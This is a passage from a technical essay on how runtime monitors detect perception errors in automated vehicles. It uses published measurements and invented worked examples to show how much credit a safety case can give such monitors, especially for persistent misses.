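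The researchers trained and tested it on nuScenes recordings with two labelled frames a second. They counted a frame as an error if at least one road user in the corridor ahead had no reported object within 3 metres. The corridor was 50 metres long and extended 5.5 metres to each side. By this definition, 918 of the 6,019 test frames (15.25 per cent) were errors.

The best version, which used only the two earlier points in the network, had an AUROC of 0.704. AUROC is the probability that the monitor gives a random error frame a higher score than a random error-free one, so guessing scores 0.5. The same monitor scored 0.686 with a single frame. A monitor based on the detector's highest confidence score did worse than guessing, at 0.436, probably because frames with misses tend to contain more objects.

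A car has to turn these scores into alarms. Lowering the alarm threshold catches more errors but causes more false alarms. In the table, the false-alarm rate is the share of error-free frames that set off an alarm. The last two columns follow from the published rates and the number of test frames.

| Error frames caught | False-alarm rate | Alarms that are correct | False alarms per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
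| 50% | 0.239 | 27% | 24 |
| 80% | 0.502 | 22% | 51 |
| 90% | 0.642 | 20% | 65 |
| 95% | 0.759 | 18% | 77 |
| 99% | at least 0.919, in every configuration | at most 16% | at least 93 |

A car that braked for every alarm at the 95 per cent setting would brake in about three-quarters of the frames in which the detector had missed nothing. Some of those alarms would merge into one long period of braking, but the car would still be almost undrivable. Only 18 per cent of the alarms would be correct, compared with about 15 per cent for alarms raised at random.

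The 50 per cent setting isn't usable for braking either. It misses half the error frames and still raises a false alarm every two or three seconds. Limiting false alarms to one an hour at two frames a second would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.00016, roughly 1,450 times lower than 0.239.

Yatbaz and colleagues propose TRIM as a lightweight extra signal to combine with other evidence, not as a safety mechanism on its own. Its second network takes about 0.16 milliseconds per frame. A car might respond to a high score by recording the frame or taking a closer look with another sensor. Slowing down would be milder than braking hard, but still annoying at 24 false alarms a minute.

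TRIM also depends on the detector's own activations. If a missed pedestrian produces the same activations as an empty road, no monitor that reads only those activations can detect the miss. Of the points in the network that TRIM reads, the latest was the least informative, with an AUROC of 0.637 on its own, compared with 0.694 for the middle one. This is consistent with some evidence being lost on the way to the object list, though the points also differ in resolution.

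The results don't show whether TRIM can detect persistent misses, because the evaluation scores each frame separately and doesn't distinguish brief misses from long ones. An alarm also doesn't indicate which object is missing. The monitor may partly be responding to crowded scenes, where at least one miss is more likely. Comparing TRIM with a simple count of the objects in view would help settle this, but the baselines didn't include such a count.

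TRIM could predict a miss half a second ahead about as well as one in the current frame. Yatbaz and colleagues point out that persistent errors may contribute to this result, since a miss that has already begun will often still be there half a second later. The prediction may therefore be less useful for braking than it sounds. They tested only one detector on one dataset. According to Ferreira and colleagues, researchers haven't agreed on which layers to monitor, and results vary widely between datasets.

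### Temporal rules over image representations

Another option is to compare the camera image with reference images, using a separate network. Embedding Temporal Logic, the method that Kapoor and colleagues introduced in 2026, uses an encoder, which converts an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Similar scenes should have embeddings that lie close together. A basic statement in the logic is true when

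min over g of ‖z − z_g‖ ≤ ε

where z is the embedding of the current image, each z_g is the embedding of a reference image, and ε is a threshold. Temporal operators then combine these statements into rules.

In one example, the reference images show an empty robot gripper, and the rule requires the gripper to stay empty. Four successive images have distances of 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427 from the reference images, and the threshold is 0.409. The fourth image, in which the gripper has grasped the object, exceeds the threshold and violates the rule.

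The threshold determines how many events the monitor misses. Kapoor and colleagues set it using conformal prediction, which provides a statistical guarantee. From each calibration recording, they take the largest distance at which the statement was really true. With 99 recordings and a target of 90 per cent, the threshold is the 90th smallest of these distances. For a simulated car-like robot driving to a goal, a threshold chosen to balance precision and recall gave a recall of 0.83 and a precision of 0.87. The conformal threshold raised recall to 0.93 and lowered precision to 0.79.

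This guarantee also depends on new scenes resembling the calibration recordings, which is doubtful for the unusual objects that detectors miss. On real recordings of robot arms, the method had an average F1 score of 0.813, compared with 0.390 for Qwen2-VL, a general vision-language model. The method identified the order of the steps correctly in four of five recordings.

A developer could write a rule that whenever the image resembles reference images of a pedestrian in the road, the object list must include a pedestrian. If the encoder were a separate network, this comparison wouldn't rely on the detector, although both would still depend on the same camera. But one distant pedestrian covers few pixels and might hardly change the embedding of a whole street. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the encoder separates the relevant concepts well. They haven't tested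 it on missed road users, and their F1 scores can't be converted into false alarms per hour of driving.

### Maps, roadside sensors and other vehicles

A map can reveal when a detector misses traffic lights or other fixed objects, and it can expose some wrong labels. If the map records every lamp post on a street and the detector reports one somewhere else, that object could be a pedestrian. The map doesn't depend on the current weather or on the detector, but it can't include pedestrians, and every new lamp post would cause false alarms until someone updated the map. The comparison also requires an accurate estimate of the car's position.

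Other road users can provide live evidence. Castelino, Rothemann and colleagues (2024) propose in *Connected Vehicle Perception Monitoring* that nearby cars and roadside sensors send their object lists to a monitor. The monitor combines the lists into a common model of the scene, then compares each car's list with this model to find missed and false objects. Pedestrians and cyclists could also send their positions from their phones. Phone positions are perhaps the reference most independent of the car's sensors, but they cover only people who carry a phone and share their location, and they may be several metres out.

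A second car views the scene from a different direction, so a parked van that hides a child from one car may not hide her from the other. If both cars run the same software, they may still miss the same objects, so a test team has to measure the correlation between their misses. When a common model combines the cars' object lists, it should leave out the list from the car under test. Otherwise, that car's error could carry over into the model used to check it.

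Messages arrive late and at different times, which makes it hard to match objects between lists. Suppose a message takes 0.2 seconds and the monitor matches objects that are less than 2 metres apart. In that time, a cyclist riding at 6 metres per second moves 1.2 metres and still matches, but a car driving at 15 metres per second moves 3 metres and doesn't. Unless the monitor corrects for the delay, it will report both a missed car and a false one. It can correct for the delay by predicting the car's current position, but the prediction adds error.

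Castelino and colleagues suggest that analysing the messages afterwards could reduce such mistakes, but the system could then not react in real time. They also discuss ignoring vehicles whose messages arrive too late, though this might exclude the only car that saw the pedestrian. Their paper describes a concept and a plan to test it in a simulator, so it gives no detection or false-alarm rates.

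### Manoeuvres that make a fault visible

A car can also create new evidence by moving. Suppose a calibration error makes a camera report every distance 5 per cent too long. A parked car 40 metres away appears at 42 metres, and nothing contradicts this while the self-driving car waits. After it drives 10 metres forward, the parked car appears at 31.5 metres. The reported distance has fallen by 10.5 metres but the wheel sensors have measured only 10, which reveals the fault. If the camera instead added a constant 2 metres, the distance would go from 42 to 32 metres and the manoeuvre would reveal nothing. (All these numbers are invented.)

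Han and colleagues developed a method that chooses such movements automatically. It starts with a list of possible faults and predicts how each would affect a set of test results after each available movement. It favours the movement that would best distinguish the faults from each other and from normal operation, but penalises straying too far from the planned route. After each movement, it updates the probability of every fault.

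The test used a simulated spacecraft that navigated around an asteroid with a camera. The faults were a fast-changing scene, a damaged lens and poor lighting. When these were severe, every method found the fault within 0.4 seconds, including those that didn't choose movements. When they were mild, only the method that chose movements identified all of them. Random movements worked less well, so the choice of movement matters.

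The method assumes that only one fault occurs at a time and that it is on the list. That is reasonable for a damaged lens but harder to justify for a neural detector, which can fail on objects nobody anticipated. A car also can't experiment as freely as a spacecraft. Slowing down is usually the safest option because it gives the car more frames and more time to stop, whereas swerving could endanger someone else.

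Ordinary driving provides some of the same evidence without a special manoeuvre, such as the car's own speed, which PercepGuard uses.

### Evidence that arrives after the danger has passed

Many detectors miss a distant object but find it later from close up, and the later detection can reveal the earlier miss. For example, a car travelling at 12 metres per second might first report a standing pedestrian when she is 12 metres away. If the recordings show that she was in plain view from 48 metres, the detector missed her for three seconds. Software can find such cases by working out where the object was in earlier frames and checking whether the object list included it.

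Using later detections to check earlier ones works best for objects that stand still. If a walking person's speed is uncertain by 0.5 metres per second, her position three seconds earlier is uncertain by 1.5 metres. The software also has to check that nothing was hiding her then. A closer view can also correct an earlier classification, for instance when a distant "pedestrian" turns out to be a cyclist.

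If the detector never finds an object, looking back over the recording can't reveal it, but a recorded lidar check or another car's object list may. Both can be much more sensitive when used in review, because a false alarm takes a few seconds of someone's time instead of causing an emergency stop.

Ramanagopal and colleagues used the errors they found to map where their detectors failed. In Oxford, several junctions had about twice the error rate of others that looked similar. Engineers can use such a map to decide where to test more, or where a car should drive more slowly until they fix the problem.

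Human reviewers can find errors of any kind, including wrong classes, which most of the automatic references can't find. According to Ferreira and colleagues, companies commonly store large numbers of frames to be labelled after the drive, usually by hand. Reviewers should see the recordings without the detector's boxes. Even then they make mistakes, and they can't see a pedestrian whom the camera didn't capture.

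Test drivers' reports are not enough to reveal consistent errors. Ramanagopal and colleagues point out that drivers easily notice when the car detects an object that isn't there, because it stops or swerves for no reason. A missed object often has no visible effect unless it is in the car's path. According to Ferreira and colleagues, asking a driver to take over when a monitor raises an alarm is also risky if the situation demands a fast reaction.

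TRIM could be more useful here than for braking. At the 50 per cent setting, it flags about 1,680 of the 6,019 test frames. A reviewer who looked only at those would find an error in 27 per cent of them, compared with 15 per cent of frames picked at random. But half of the errors are in the unflagged frames, about one in nine of which contains an error, so reviewers also need a random sample of unflagged frames.

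### Published measurements for each kind of error

Raw range data, activations, image representations and speed checks can arrive in time for the vehicle to brake. Messages from other vehicles and evidence from manoeuvres may also arrive in time if the delay is short. A later view usually comes too late, and human review always does. In the table, "not measured" means none of the works discussed above gives a result for that kind of error.

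| Evidence | Persistent miss | Stable wrong class | Constant position offset | Error shared by camera and lidar | Adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw range data | Introduced misses tolerated in simulation | Not measured | Recall above 90% from 0.4 m | Not measured | Not measured |
| Second camera or tracker | Not measured (average precision up to 0.94 for other misses) | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
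| Detector's activations | Not measured separately (95% of all error frames caught, with a false-alarm rate of 0.759) | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Rules over image representations | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Maps, roadside sensors and other vehicles | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
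| Speed of the car and the object | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | 96.9–99.4% of informed attacks detected in a simulator |
| Deliberate manoeuvres | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Later, nearer view | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Human review | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

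## Deciding what a safety case may claim from a monitor

The claim "the monitor detects perception failures" is almost impossible to check because it doesn't specify which failures or what share of them the monitor catches. Published tests rarely provide these details, since few measure persistent errors separately. A developer can still make a narrower claim, and a safety-case template helps show what it must contain.

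### Where the monitor enters the argument

Salay and colleagues call their template the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP). It connects a detector's test results to the risk of a crash. The top claim is that the probability of a crash caused by a perception error stays below a limit γ. The template divides this limit among hazardous situations, such as approaching a stopped car, and reserves a part, γ_res, for situations that the hazard analysis has left out:

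γ ≥ γ_res + Σ γᵢ

The limit for each situation is a product of three probabilities:

γᵢ ≥ exposure × misperception rate × crash rate

Exposure is how often the car meets the situation. The misperception rate is how often the detector then makes a dangerous sequence of errors, and the crash rate is how often such a sequence ends in a crash. The lowest-level claims rest on tests or other data, and all higher-level claims are calculated from them, so a reader can trace each number to the top.

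In the stopped-car example, Salay and colleagues assume that there is one stopped car every 500 metres, that the system misperceives about one in 10,000 of the cars it approaches and, to be cautious, that every misperception causes a crash. This gives an upper limit of about one crash per 5,000 kilometres. The actual rate may be lower, but no regulator would accept that limit, and a developer in this position might well add a monitor.

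ISCaP has no box for a monitor. An alarm doesn't stop the detector from making an error, so the monitor can't lower the misperception rate. It can lower the crash rate. If c is the monitor's coverage of the dangerous errors in a situation, and r is the probability that the car avoids the crash after an alarm, then

crash rate = 1 − c · r

With invented values of c = 0.9 and r = 0.95, the crash rate falls from 1 to 0.145, and the limit becomes one crash in about 35,000 kilometres.

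The safety case then depends on c. Salay and colleagues suggest estimating the crash rate by adding random errors to simulated drives and counting the crashes. Dropping detections at random from frame to frame causes flicker that will set off a consistency-based monitor, so the crash rate will look low. But if the simulation removes the stopped car from every frame, the monitor will not raise an alarm and the crash rate will be 1.

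The template also assumes that the rest of the vehicle works as designed. A consistency-based monitor that raises no alarm during a persistent miss is working as designed, so this assumption doesn't cover the errors the monitor cannot detect, and the safety case needs separate claims about them.

Salvi and colleagues filled in the template for their monitored camera detector but gave the monitor no credit, so the crash rate stayed at 1. Their benchmark suggests that this was wise. Judging by the published rates, the detector hazardously missed a car ahead in roughly 11 images. The monitor caught none of these misses and raised false alarms on 3.2 per cent of images. With so few misses, this result is still compatible with a monitor that catches up to 24 per cent of them. A neural-network monitor caught about 85 per cent of the misses but raised false alarms on 77 per cent of images.

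Salvi and colleagues argue that their monitor had little left to improve because they had already excluded the conditions in which the detector was unreliable. They may be right, but this is a reason to credit the exclusions rather than the monitor.

### ISO 21448 and unknown failures

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually cited as ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise even though nothing in the vehicle has broken. It attributes them to "functional insufficiencies" of specification or performance. A detector that never reports a pedestrian in an unusual costume has a performance insufficiency. A monitor with no rule for objects the detector misses has an insufficient specification, at least if the safety case relies on the monitor to find them.

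The standard aims to eliminate unreasonable risk, not all errors. Engineers who work with it commonly sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, then try to shrink the group that is both unknown and hazardous. Listing a monitor's blind spots helps because it turns some unknown failures into known ones that a team can test for.

Some failures will stay unknown, and in ISCaP their share of the risk belongs in γ_res. Salay and colleagues suggest basing γ_res on a catalogue of crash scenarios that covers 99.4 per cent of reported light-vehicle crashes, which leaves 0.6 per cent. They point out that this assumes crash data from human drivers also apply to automated vehicles. The assumption looks weakest for persistent errors, such as failing to detect an overturned lorry directly ahead, which few human drivers would make while looking at it.

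The ISO standard also covers activities during the operation phase, so the work continues after the car goes on sale. A log of alarms isn't enough for this work, because it omits the errors that the monitor missed.

The 2022 edition is still current, but it is being revised. The revision began on 14 October 2025, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN, and ISO had a working draft by 3 July 2026. Developers may also use ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, and UL 4600, on safety cases for autonomous products. A safety case should name the edition of each standard it follows. Whichever standards it follows, the coverage figure for a particular monitor has to come from the developer's own tests.

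### A thousand errors, 68 of them dangerous

Suppose a test finds 1,000 perception errors, 900 of them transient and 100 persistent. The monitor catches 99 per cent of the transient errors and none of the persistent ones. Fifty of the persistent errors are hazardous, but only 18 of the transient ones are, because the tracker usually bridges a gap of a frame or two. All these numbers are invented, and the fraction in the table is an expected value.

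| Kind of error | Errors | Caught | Hazardous errors | Hazardous errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transient | 900 | 891 | 18 | 17.82 |
| Persistent | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 891 (89.1%) | 68 | 17.82 (26.2%) |

A developer could truthfully report that the monitor catches 89.1 per cent of perception errors. But if that figure were used as c in the ISCaP formula, the result would be 7.4 hazardous errors without an alarm. The real number is 50.2, so the calculation would understate the risk by a factor of nearly seven.

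The monitor already detects transient errors well, so catching all of them would raise its coverage of hazardous errors only from 26.2 to 26.5 per cent. Catching half of the persistent errors instead would raise coverage to 63 per cent.

The monitor's total coverage also depends on the detector. If an update removes half of the transient errors and changes nothing else, the car becomes safer, but the same monitor's coverage drops from 89.1 to 81 per cent for all errors and from 26.2 to 15.1 per cent for hazardous errors. A single coverage figure goes out of date whenever the mix of errors changes. Figures for each kind of error are more stable, though a new detector's errors of a given kind may be harder to catch.

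The calculation assumes that the monitor also catches 99 per cent of the hazardous transient errors. It may not, because the hazardous ones may last longer or involve more distant objects. If all nine transient errors that the monitor missed were hazardous, its coverage of hazardous errors would be only 13.2 per cent. So the team has to count hazardous errors separately, and 18 are too few. Even if the monitor caught all 18, the team could only claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that it catches at least 85 per cent of such errors. To show 99 per cent with the same confidence, the monitor would have to catch about 300 hazardous errors without a miss.

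### What silence is worth

It is tempting to read a silent monitor as a sign that all is well. Suppose that one encounter in 1,000 involves a persistent error that the monitor never flags, and that the monitor raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of encounters without any error. It is then silent in 95 per cent of the error-free encounters and in all of those with the persistent error. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the error, given silence, is

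0.001 × 1 / (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.95) ≈ 0.00105

The monitor's silence slightly raises the probability that the track is wrong, from 0.100 to about 0.105 per cent, because noise in an ordinary track occasionally sets off the monitor, while the steady wrong track in this example never does. If the wrong track set off the monitor as often as an ordinary one, the probability would stay at 0.100 per cent.

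For a transient error that the monitor detects 99 per cent of the time, the same calculation gives about 0.001 per cent, so the absence of an alarm is strong evidence against such an error.

Both kinds of error occur on real roads. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 0.9 per cent of encounters involve a transient error and 0.1 per cent a persistent one. When the monitor raises no alarm, the probability of any error falls from 1 per cent to about 0.12 per cent. This is a real benefit, but about 92 per cent of the remaining errors are persistent. At these rates, if a fleet reported a million silent encounters as evidence of safety, more than 1,000 of them would involve persistent errors.

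### What share of dangerous cases is consistent

If s is the share of dangerous errors that are consistent, a consistency-based monitor's coverage of dangerous errors can't exceed 1 − s. In the invented example, s is 50/68, or about 74 per cent. The tests of perception monitors described so far don't report s for a real car.

The closest measurement comes from a different kind of monitor. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) studied Alpamayo 1.5, an NVIDIA model that takes in camera images and produces a short written explanation and a planned path for the next 6.4 seconds. The monitor checks whether the path does what the text describes, so "consistent" here means that the text and the path agree, not that the perception outputs agree over time. The study is useful because people labelled consistency and safety separately, which shows how often one occurs without the other.

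The researchers collected 150 pairs of texts and paths in a simulator built from recordings of real drives. They set aside 50 pairs with unreliable texts, most of which described something the camera images didn't support. They also assembled a second set of 15 unsafe plans from hazardous or unusual scenes.

| Plans with a reliable text | Inconsistent | Consistent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main set, unsafe | 7 | 2 | 9 |
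| Main set, safe | 19 | 72 | 91 |
| Hazardous scenes, unsafe | 10 | 5 | 15 |

Even a perfect consistency monitor would have missed two of the nine unsafe plans in the main set and five of the 15 in the other set. The best monitor in the study, which gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 the path's position relative to the lane, flagged all seven inconsistent unsafe plans. It also raised false alarms on 18 of the 91 safe plans.

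The monitor raised no alarm on 75 plans, and two of those (2.7 per cent) were unsafe, compared with 9 per cent of all the plans. The absence of an alarm was some evidence of safety here because most of the unsafe plans were inconsistent, but nobody has shown that most perception errors are inconsistent.

The 50 discarded pairs, which included another eight unsafe plans, may matter more than the 100 that remained. If a text describes a vehicle that isn't there and the path swerves around it, the text and path are consistent, much as a wrong label can stay the same from frame to frame. Depending on how many of the eight plans matched their texts, consistent plans could make up from 12 to 59 per cent of the 17 unsafe plans.

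The samples are also very small. Two out of nine is compatible with a true share anywhere from 3 to 60 per cent, and five out of 15 with 12 to 62 per cent. One person labelled most of the main set. A second checked only ten pairs and agreed on nearly all of them, but agreed on only 14 of 18 consistency labels in the hazardous scenes. The study covers one model in one simulator, and Yu and colleagues chose the scenes for variety, so the counts don't show how common unsafe plans are in ordinary driving.

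A test team could apply the same design to a perception monitor. One group labels each error as dangerous or harmless. A second group, which sees neither those labels nor the monitor's alarms, judges whether the outputs break any of the monitor's rules. The share of dangerous errors that break no rule is an estimate of s.

### How much weight a monitor can carry

Some engineers see a monitor as a main reason to accept a perception system that nobody can fully verify. Ferreira and colleagues explain that the usual checks before release are often not enough, because a neural network has no complete specification and no test can cover every scene. A monitor, they add, can be simple enough to make highly reliable. Salay and colleagues mention a 2021 safety-case template by Bloomfield and colleagues that assumes monitors will guard the learned components.

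Verifying a monitor shows only that it applies its rules correctly, and those rules may still miss dangerous errors. A safety case can rely on the monitor only where someone has proved what a check will detect, as Bansal and colleagues did for lidar obstacles above a certain height, and only while the proof's assumptions hold. For all other errors, the safety case still needs direct evidence about the detector.

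On a more modest view, the monitor is one layer of protection, and its coverage must be known for each kind of error. Ferreira and colleagues recommend something similar. They note that a monitor may detect errors well under one threat and badly under another, so developers should test it against every threat their safety analysis identifies.

Measuring coverage for every kind of error in every driving condition may require too much data. If showing 99 per cent coverage takes about 300 hazardous errors, five kinds of error in four driving conditions take 6,000. Hazardous errors are rare, so the team would have to create most of them artificially, and artificial errors may be easier to catch than real ones. But a developer doesn't have to measure everything, because the safety case can assume zero coverage wherever data are missing. The crash rate for that kind of error then stays at 1, and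 the detector's own error rate has to be low enough without the monitor's help. The safety case also shouldn't combine two monitors with 90 per cent coverage each into a claim of 99 per cent unless tests of both on the same errors support it. The two monitors may miss the same errors, so their joint miss rate has to be measured, as do the joint failure rates of sensors.

This approach can't deal with a kind of error that nobody has listed, and that weakness is the best argument for driving more cautiously. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) argues that engineers should design driving policies with missed and misclassified objects in mind, instead of assuming perfect perception.

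Driving cautiously works well when the detector is late. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the detector first reports a pedestrian 12 metres away, and the car starts braking half a second later at 7 metres per second squared. At 14 metres per second, the car needs 21 metres to stop and hits her. At 8 metres per second, it needs less than 9 metres and stops in time. If the detector never reports her, the car hits her at either speed, though with about a third as much kinetic energy at the lower speed.

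A car that was cautious everywhere would be unable to drive. *Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find the places where an unseen object would matter, by placing a hypothetical object at one point after another and checking whether the planning software would change its action. For a moving car deciding whether to brake, these places form a corridor ahead of it. If the car treated the whole corridor as occupied, it would have to brake on an empty road. Ferreira and colleagues similarly consider stopping for every sensed object too conservative.

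Pham Cong and colleagues run a detector on the whole image at low resolution, then use the corridor to choose which parts to process again at high resolution. On three sets of driving recordings, this method used about a quarter of the pixels, and the car's action matched that of full high-resolution detection in about 98 per cent of frames. The method doesn't fix persistent errors, because an object missed at both resolutions stays missed. A test team could still use it to decide which misses to count as hazardous.

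Caution is easier to defend when it applies only in selected conditions. In the model used in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), the same probability of perception failure does more harm on open road than at junctions at high speed, and the reverse at low speed. A developer could lower the speed limit in conditions where the monitor is known to miss perception errors, or keep the car out of those conditions. In ISCaP, avoiding a condition lowers the exposure and driving slowly lowers the crash rate, and neither requires the monitor to detect anything.

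The planning software needs its own tests, however. *EMPERROR* (2024) trained a model to imitate the mistakes of three camera detectors and fed those mistakes to a planner that had learned to drive from examples. Even minor, plausible errors could make the planner behave unsafely. A planner that seems cautious when given a correct object list may therefore still drive unsafely when the list contains errors.

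### Rewriting the claim

With invented numbers, "the monitor detects perception failures" could become:

*On dry urban roads in daylight, at up to 50 kilometres an hour, monitor version 3.1 raises an alarm in time for the car to stop in at least 97 per cent of hazardous transient errors in which a reported road user disappears from the object list or changes class. The safety case takes no credit from the monitor for persistent misses, stable wrong labels, constant position offsets, errors shared by the camera and the lidar, or physical adversarial patches.*

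The second sentence matters as much as the first because it identifies the risks that need other evidence. Regulators may want the same information. NHTSA, for instance, has asked Tesla to describe the reduced-visibility conditions that its system cannot recognise.

The claim holds only if the monitor reads the detector's output before the tracker fills any gaps. The car must also brake when the alarm sounds, and false alarms must be rare enough that nobody is tempted to weaken the response. The errors in the tests must resemble those on the road, and the detector, tracker, sensors and thresholds must be the versions the team tested.

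To support the 97 per cent figure, the team added 400 hazardous transient errors to 400 separate encounters, and the monitor raised an alarm in time in 396. That is 99 per cent, but allowing for chance, it supports a claim of only about 97.7 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Persistent errors need a different kind of evidence. For persistent misses, the team checked 3,000 road users against an independent reference and found none that the detector missed throughout, so the rate of such misses is below about one in 1,000. In the ISCaP calculation, the crash rate is 1 − 0.97r for these transient errors and stays at 1 for the persistent ones.

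The safety case should also state in advance what would overturn the claim:

| Field data | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 11 or more late or absent alarms among 200 hazardous transient errors | Withdraw the 97 per cent figure |
| 7 or more persistent misses among 3,000 newly checked road users | Withdraw the limit of one in 1,000 |
| A crash or near miss after a persistent error | Stop driving in that condition until the team has tested it |
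| A change to the detector, tracker, sensors or thresholds | Suspend the claim until the team has repeated the tests |

If the monitor misses 3 per cent of transient errors, the chance of 11 or more misses in 200 such errors is less than 5 per cent. The chance of seven or more persistent misses in 3,000 is also less than 5 per cent if the true rate is one in 1,000. Reviewers have to draw these samples at random from all recordings, including those in which the monitor raised no alert, and check them against an independent reference.
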